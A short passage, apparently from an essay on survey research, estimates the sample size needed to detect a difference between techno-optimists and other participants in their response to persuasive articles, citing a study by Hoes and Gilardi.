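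Such an experiment would be large but feasible. It would have 16 groups, based on four articles and tasks, two measurement times and, in the simplest case, two kinds of participant, such as techno-optimists and everyone else. Each group needs about 785 people, by the sample-size formula for interactions, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two kinds of participant. That is about 12,600 people in all if both kinds are equally common. Adjusting for the opinions people gave weeks earlier would reduce the total to about 6,400, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between earlier and later opinions. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that. Detecting a difference of 0.08 would take about 40,000 people even with that adjustment, but campaigners could safely ignore a backlash that small.
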